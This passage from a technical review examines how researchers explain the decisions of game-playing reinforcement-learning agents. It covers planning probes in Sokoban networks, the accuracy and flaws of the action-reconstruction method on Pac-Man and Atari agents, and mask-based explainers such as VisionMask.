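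To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the agent's internal values to mark the short route as never used and to mark the first step of the long one.

| Layer edited | Agent takes its long route | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes the box along its long route | Same, with random edits |
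|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently uses the plan. The experiment shows less clearly how far ahead the plan's influence reaches, because the edits included the first step of the long route, which may be close to the agent.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, provide evidence about longer ranges. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. On difficult standard levels, changing the direction the network had stored for a box changed the push accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

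The agent also solved 4.7 per cent more levels when the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, which gave it time to develop its plan. In the levels that it solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The same network can therefore respond mostly to what is near when it has to move at once, and take account of later consequences when it has more time.

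In a second paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plan in particular *channels*, grids of internal values with one value for each square of the board. Some channels mainly hold moves for the next 10 steps, and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen plan channels by 41.3 per cent.

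The values in these channels do not shrink as a route gets longer, although the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. The agent usually prefers short routes because it builds each route outwards from the box and backwards from the target, a few squares at a time, and settles on the route that connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

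The plan weakens with distance on boards much larger than those used in training. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 board the values faded before the route was complete. Multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2 let the agent solve one such level. How far the agent could plan therefore depended partly on the boards it had trained on, so knowing the discount factor alone would not have been enough to predict it.

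Bush and colleagues also looked for plans in a small version of Pac-Man, which is closer to the game that Chen and colleagues studied. They found little sign of a plan for the whole game, but they could use probes to predict which squares the agent would leave over the next 16 steps. The maze was only 13 by 13 squares, so 16 steps can cover a lot of it. These results are preliminary and include no interventions, so they do not show that the later steps influence the next one. If the later steps do influence it, a filter that keeps only features within a few squares of the agent could miss part of the agent's reasons.

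### When proportionality is a fair assumption

Proportionality is a reasonable starting assumption when rewards and dangers are frequent, most moves are easy to undo, and nothing on the screen acts as a counter or a signal. Moves are easier to undo in Pac-Man, where a player can usually go back for a missed pellet, than in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner loses the game. Even in Pac-Man, proportionality can fail when little food is left or when the agent has to decide whether to save a capsule for later.

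An analyst can check the assumption for a particular agent by extending the test that Chen and colleagues used. Instead of altering one distance at a time, the analyst alters everything beyond a distance λ and measures

$$F(\lambda)=\text{share of states in which } a(s_{>\lambda})\neq a(s)$$

where $s_{>\lambda}$ is the altered state. This avoids the problem with the three pellets in the corridor, because all of them change together. If $F(6)$ is 0.02, an explanation limited to six squares leaves out something that can change the move in at least 2 per cent of states.

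That average can be low even when the explanation often fails in important situations. Suppose there is no food within six squares of Pac-Man in 5 per cent of states, and that distant features change the move in 40 per cent of those states and never in the rest. The overall figure is then only 2 per cent, but the explanation is unreliable in the situations where a user might wonder where Pac-Man is going. The analyst should therefore report results separately for different situations, such as early and late in the game, and keep distant features in the explanation wherever they matter.

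The alterations should produce states that the game allows, so moving a ghost or removing a pellet is safer than deleting walls. Several alterations are better than one, because a distant ghost may matter in one corridor but not in another. Scores, timers and other displays need a separate test because they have no meaningful distance from the agent.

Recording how much the action probabilities change also helps, since a feature can make a move much less likely without changing which move the agent chooses. If the agent has a memory, altering a single frame is not enough, so the analyst should either start a new game with the altered features or let the agent play on for several steps, and then compare its moves with those in an unaltered game.

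The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. The Sokoban agent in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however much computing time it had. So a value of λ that works in one maze may be wrong for the same network in a larger one.

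## How well does action reconstruction meet the three properties?

Chen and colleagues designed action reconstruction, a vote among nearby features, with the three properties in mind. A cut-off distance λ is also central to this method.

### From scores to votes

An ordinary attribution explains one action. To label the features, Chen and colleagues compute one attribution for every action and give each feature the action for which it scores highest. If $g(s,f_a)_i$ is the score of feature $i$ for action $a$, its label is

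$$G(s)_i=\arg\max_a\, g(s,f_a)_i$$

The list of labels is called a *behaviour-level attribution*. A pellet to the north should get the label "north", and a ghost in the same place should get "south". Occlusion needs no extra runs to produce these labels, because each run of the network returns outputs for all the actions, while gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each action.

In the earlier Pac-Man state, the Q-values are 41 for west, 40 for north, 33 for east and 20 for south. Removing the pellet just to the west lowers only the value of west, so the pellet's label is "west". Removing the ghost to the east raises only the value of east, from 33 to 45. With raw Q-values, the ghost scores −12 for east and 0 for the other three actions, which leaves those three tied. With action probabilities, as in the main experiments, it scores 0.71 for west, 0.26 for north, 0 for south and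 −0.98 for east, so its label is "west".

When a feature only makes one rejected action worse, removing it shrinks the probabilities of all the other actions by the same factor. The most probable action, which the network has already chosen, therefore loses the most probability. As a result, such a feature always counts in favour of the action that the rule is trying to predict, wherever the feature is.

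The labels also discard the size of the scores. A pellet that raises the probability of west by 0.001 gets the same vote as one that raises it by 0.5.

For the vote, let $r_i$ be the distance from the agent to feature $i$. The basic rule counts only features within λ:

$$\hat f_\lambda(s)=\arg\max_a\,\big|\{i : r_i\le\lambda,\ G(s)_i=a\}\big|$$

The other version lets every feature vote but gives distant ones less weight:

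$$\hat f_k(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,G(s)_i=a} e^{-r_i^2}$$

Suppose there are six pellets at distances 1, 2, 2, 5, 6 and 6, with the labels west, north, north, east, east and east.

| Rule | West | North | East | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | West |
| Vote, λ = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | North |
| Vote, λ = 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | East |
| Weighted vote, distances in squares | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.00 | West |
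| Weighted vote, distances divided by 6 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 1.24 | North |
| Weighted vote, distances divided by 29 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.89 | East |

The labels are the same in every row, but either rule can predict any of the three moves. Dividing by 6 sets the largest distance in this state to 1, and dividing by 29 sets the largest possible distance in a 20-by-11 maze to 1.

Chen and colleagues scale λ to lie between 0 and 1, but do not say whether the weighted vote uses scaled distances. This matters because, if distances are measured in squares, one pellet at distance 1 has as much weight as 20 pellets at distance 2, and only eight squares are at distance 2. The weighted vote would then almost always follow the nearest pellet.

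Chen and colleagues probably scaled the distances in the image games. In the first version of their paper, they give 80 as the closest distance between the ship and an alien in Space Invaders. Without scaling, that alien's weight would be $e^{-6400}$, which is too small for a computer's standard number format, so all the aliens would have a weight of zero.

### How often the prediction is right

*Agreement* is the share of states in which the prediction matches the network's preferred action:

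$$L(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_a Q(a,s)=\hat f(s)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues estimated it using 7,419 frames from 30 games for the Pac-Man agent that receives grids, and 6,000 frames from 20 games for each other agent. Only food votes in the Pac-Man results below, only aliens in Space Invaders and only bricks in Breakout. In the image games, a program first found these objects by comparing the screen with templates or, in Breakout, by sliding a brick-sized window across it.

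In each cell, the first number is for the vote within the best λ and the second is for the weighted vote. The "chance" column is 1 divided by the number of actions.

| Game | Chance | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grids | 0.25 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.65 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, images | 0.11 | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.32, 0.15 |
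| Ms. Pac-Man, attention-based agent | 0.11 | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | 0.17 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.25 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.44, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.38, 0.27 |

Occlusion does well on the grids, where the gradient methods barely beat chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gradient methods do poorly because they use impossible states. Chen and colleagues recommend occlusion in general, but the case for it is much weaker on images, where plain gradient has the highest score in Space Invaders and comes close to occlusion in Breakout.

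SARFA's scores on the grids are lower than occlusion's, and Chen and colleagues noticed that when little food was left, it often gave nearby pellets labels other than the agent's move. They suspect the part of the formula called $K$ but could not explain why the amount of food should matter. One possible cause is that labelling requires a SARFA score for every action, including those that become more probable when the pellet disappears. For these, Δp is negative, and the harmonic mean misbehaves. With $K=0.5$ and $\Delta p=-0.6$, the score is

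$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times(-0.6)}{0.5-0.6}=6$$

An action that the pellet counts against would thus beat any action it supports, since supported actions can score at most 1. Large negative values are more likely when few pellets remain, because each pellet then matters more. The opposed action would not win this way if the program set negative values to zero, but the paper's definition doesn't mention that step.

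### Missing baselines

Chance is a weak baseline because agents use some actions more often than others. Always naming the most frequent action would be a better baseline, but Chen and colleagues do not report how well that performs.

A rule that always names the same action could do very well at action reconstruction without explaining anything. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of a different Ms. Pac-Man agent by covering the parts of the screen that an explanation marked as unimportant. With LIME's explanations, the agent still chose the same action in 85 per cent of states, but the average of the separate shares for each of the nine actions was only 17 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the agent took a single action in at least 65 per cent of the states. A rule that always named that action would therefore have an agreement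 of 0.65 or more for this agent.

The agents that Chen and colleagues used may have played more varied games, but 0.46 in Breakout or 0.38 in Space Invaders is hard to interpret without the frequencies.

A comparison with simple geometry is also missing. In Chen and colleagues' grid example, occlusion labels the food to the west "west" and the food to the north "north". A rule that uses only the food's direction would assign the same labels, and a vote among such labels might reach a similar agreement without using the network.

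### The attention-based rival

Chen and colleagues took the idea of agreement from Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, and compared their rule with that paper's agent. This agent stores 20 *keys* for each action, each paired with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, $h(s)$, and compares it with the keys $h_i^a$. The Q-value is an average of the fixed values $v_i$ in which the best-matching keys count most:

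$$w_i^a=\frac{e^{h(s)\cdot h_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot h_j^a}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i^a\,v_i$$

A second part of the network learns to turn such lists of numbers back into pictures. Applied to the keys, it should show what the agent associates with, say, going right and expecting a return of 25. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures contained yellow blobs that seemed to be Pac-Man in various places. (This is the agent that went past the extra pellet.)

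To check the pictures, Annasamy and Sycara compared the current screen with each picture instead of with each key, then calculated the Q-values as before and used them to choose an action. This action matched the agent's in at most 30.76 per cent of cases. With grey, rescaled screens and another way of making the pictures, the agreement was 10.97 per cent, about what random choice among nine actions would give. They called the low agreement unfortunate and suggested that the part that makes the pictures worked poorly on keys that were not used in training.

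Three of the nine actions made up nearly 65 per cent of this agent's play, so the most frequent one must have accounted for more than a fifth. The score of 0.31, and that of any rule that narrowly beats it, is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 0.11.

Whether action reconstruction does beat it clearly depends on which part of the paper one reads, because the main text and the appendix of Chen and colleagues disagree. These are the best scores over all five attribution methods:

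| Game | Best λ (scaled) | Vote, main text | Vote, appendix | Weighted vote, main text | Weighted vote, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grids | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, images | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, attention-based agent | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Space Invaders | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Breakout | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

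The vote scores 8 percentage points higher than the rival in the main text, where occlusion is the best method, and 2 points higher in the appendix, where SARFA is the best. The weighted vote does no better than the rival in either place.

Even the larger lead would be weak evidence of a better method, because Chen and colleagues took the highest score from five methods and a range of λ values, while Annasamy and Sycara did not tune their pictures to predict moves. They wanted to know whether the pictures captured what the network had learned.

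### Choosing λ by the score it maximises

Chen and colleagues report the λ with the highest agreement, and they apparently chose it on the same frames they used to measure agreement. This makes the reported agreement somewhat too high. The effect is probably small, because they had thousands of frames and tuned only one number, but they could have avoided it by choosing λ on some games and measuring agreement on others.

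A bigger problem is that they interpret the best λ as how far the agent "sees into the future". For the grid agent, a λ of 0.15 corresponds to three or four squares, depending on which maximum distance they divided by. But agreement can fall beyond that point even if the agent takes distant food into account. All votes within λ are equal, and a larger radius usually takes in many more pellets, so the far ones can outvote the near ones even when the near ones influence the network more. The test from the previous section, which alters everything beyond λ and checks whether the move changes, measures the agent's range more directly.

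The value for Space Invaders is especially doubtful. Chen and colleagues explain the best λ of 0.01 by saying that the agent only has to deal with the closest aliens. But on a screen of 210 by 160 pixels, one per cent of the greatest possible distance is less than 3 pixels, and in their first version the closest alien was 80 pixels away. If the distances in the final version are comparable, no alien was close enough to vote, and the program had to break a tie between actions with no votes. If it did so by naming the same action every time, 0.34 would be how often the agent took that action. Only their code could confirm this suspicion, because they may have scaled the distances differently in the final version.

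### Agents with a memory

The definition of agreement assumes a network that returns Q-values, but only the attention-based agent in the image games is a Q-network. Greydanus and colleagues trained the others with A3C, in which the network learns the action probabilities directly, along with one estimate of how good the state is. For these agents, the "preferred action" can only mean the most probable one. An agent that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities will sometimes take a different action.

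These agents also remember earlier frames, so removing an object from the current frame may not remove its influence. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues reduced the memory values by 1 per cent and found that this affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle. The choice of move matters most at those moments, and a vote among objects in the current frame may miss part of the reason for that choice.

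Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents also seemed to follow the look of the corridors, which changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, and ignored both the ghosts and Pac-Man itself. If the agent that Chen and colleagues used played like this, a vote among nearby pellets would be a poor model of it, however good the labels were.

### The three properties applied to the rule

Action reconstruction satisfies user-invariance once its settings are fixed. But its developers must choose the attribution method, the value that replaces a removed feature, the distance measure, λ or the weighting formula, and the templates used to find the objects. Chen and colleagues describe their distance measures as intuitive choices that are neither unique nor optimal.

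These choices often change the predicted move. On the grids, the vote based on occlusion is right in 66 per cent of states and the one based on integrated gradients in 30 per cent, so the two must predict different moves in at least 36 per cent of states. Two laboratories that each publish a fixed rule could still tell their users different things about the same agent.

The rule is also incomplete. In Pac-Man, each kind of feature votes separately, and Chen and colleagues do not say how to combine the votes. If the food features vote for west and the ghost features vote for north, the reader has to decide which vote counts, and this violates user-invariance.

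The rule does best on implementation-invariance in the weak sense. The same procedure worked on a Q-network with grid inputs, on agents with a memory and on an agent with an attention layer. Implementation-invariance in the strong sense depends on the underlying attribution method, and all five methods that Chen and colleagues chose have it, apart from the problem with kinks.

Two networks can produce the same labels even when their scores differ. Reward shaping with a potential changes a feature's occlusion score equally for every action, so the same action still has the highest score. Multiplying all Q-values by 10 doesn't change the labels either. If the scores are computed from action probabilities instead of Q-values, shaping still makes no difference, but multiplication can. Suppose the Q-values are 2 for west and 0 for north and east, and removing a pellet lowers west by 0.5 and north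 by 1. The pellet's label is "north". After multiplication by 10, the label is "west", because north is then so unlikely that removing the pellet barely changes its probability.

Action reconstruction meets proportionality because the builder imposes it. The weighted vote gives each feature less influence the farther away it is. The vote within λ is cruder. With λ = 4, a pellet four squares away counts as much as one right beside Pac-Man, and influence drops only beyond that distance. An open maze has 4 squares at distance 1 and 16 at distance 4, so if there is food everywhere, the farthest pellets within λ together account for 40 per cent of the votes and the nearest for 10 per cent.

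In Breakout and for the attention-based agent, the best λ was around 0.6, so the most accurate votes included features more than half the maximum distance away. Limiting the explanation to the agent's immediate surroundings would have made the predictions worse.

### Watching an agent learn

Chen and colleagues also used agreement to follow how the grid agent learned. They compared a network with random weights to four networks trained for different lengths of time, which won 0, 8, 49 and 90 of 100 games. Even the trained agent that never won agreed with the ghosts' votes about as much as the better agents did, so they concluded that the agent learns to survive before it learns to win. Agreement with the scared ghosts' votes rose with the success rate, which suggested that the agent gradually learned to chase them.

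The first version of the paper also reports that the agent with a 49 per cent win rate agreed with the capsules' votes much more than the other agents did, and that its agreement with the food's votes fell faster with distance than the best agent's did. Chen and colleagues inferred that it relied on capsules and scared ghosts to win and went for only the closest food.

The conclusion about survival calls for some caution because it depends on ghosts. A ghost that only makes one rejected move worse is automatically labelled with the agent's chosen move, so agreement can be high even if the ghost has no effect on the choice. An agent that is learning to survive should also turn away when an experimenter puts a ghost in its path, but Chen and colleagues did not report testing this.

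*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes tests of this kind on Breakout agents, ten trained with each of four learning methods. The tests measured the total attribution within each object, averaged over a fixed set of 50 screens, throughout training. Early on, attribution in all the agents shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. Later, attribution returned to the bricks in the two kinds of Q-network, where they received about 60 per cent of the total, compared with about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

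When the researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-networks lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks did not measurably affect any of them. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents likewise went more often for the ball with the larger share of the attribution, even when the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

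The researchers mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method whose scores can depend on how a network is wired, but the key results also held with three other methods. Someone still has to define the objects, and the researchers note that the approach may hide relations such as distance and speed.

Their results also raise a question about action reconstruction in Breakout. Chen and colleagues explained an agent trained with A3C, which is closely related to A2C. If that agent resembles the A2C agents, most of what it responds to lies outside the bricks. But only the bricks vote, so the ball can affect the prediction only indirectly, through the network outputs used to label the bricks.

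### Later explainers

Some researchers avoid needing a stand-in by building the explanation into the agent. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) criticises earlier agents of this type for having attention maps that are hard to understand in many Atari games, and proposes a new component for extracting features from the screen. This approach fails even the weak sense of implementation-invariance, because it only works on agents built with that component.

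Zuo and colleagues keep the agent as it is and train a separate network, VisionMask, to explain it. For each action $a$, VisionMask produces a mask $m_a$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask keeps the important pixels and replaces the others with a reference picture $r$:

$$s_m=s\odot m_a+r\odot(1-m_a)$$

Training adjusts the masks until the agent chooses the same action from $s_m$ as from the full screen, and favors no action when it receives only the remaining pixels. Penalties keep the masks small and smooth. The table shows how often the agent kept its action, both over all states and as an average of the rates for each action.

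| Game | VisionMask, all states | VisionMask, average over actions | LIME, all states | LIME, average over actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Enduro | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Seaquest | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

These figures are much higher than those for action reconstruction, but they aren't directly comparable because the agent itself chooses the action here, from an altered screen, whereas Chen and colleagues predict it with a rule that a person can follow. VisionMask also has an advantage over LIME because Zuo and colleagues trained it to do well on this measure. Part of its success might come from learning which coverings push the agent towards an action, and those coverings may not show what the agent normally responds to.

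User-invariance is a weak point here too. When Zuo and colleagues used black or a blur as the reference, the masks did not look clear and reasonable to them, so they chose background colours that suited each game. Someone with a different idea of a reasonable mask might have chosen differently.

VisionMask has no term for distance, which can be an advantage because it can highlight objects that a vote among nearby objects would leave out. In one example from Seaquest, the submarine was about to dive with a full tank, and the mask placed 53.5 per cent of its importance on the oxygen display. When the researchers removed half of the display, the agent moved left along the surface instead of diving.
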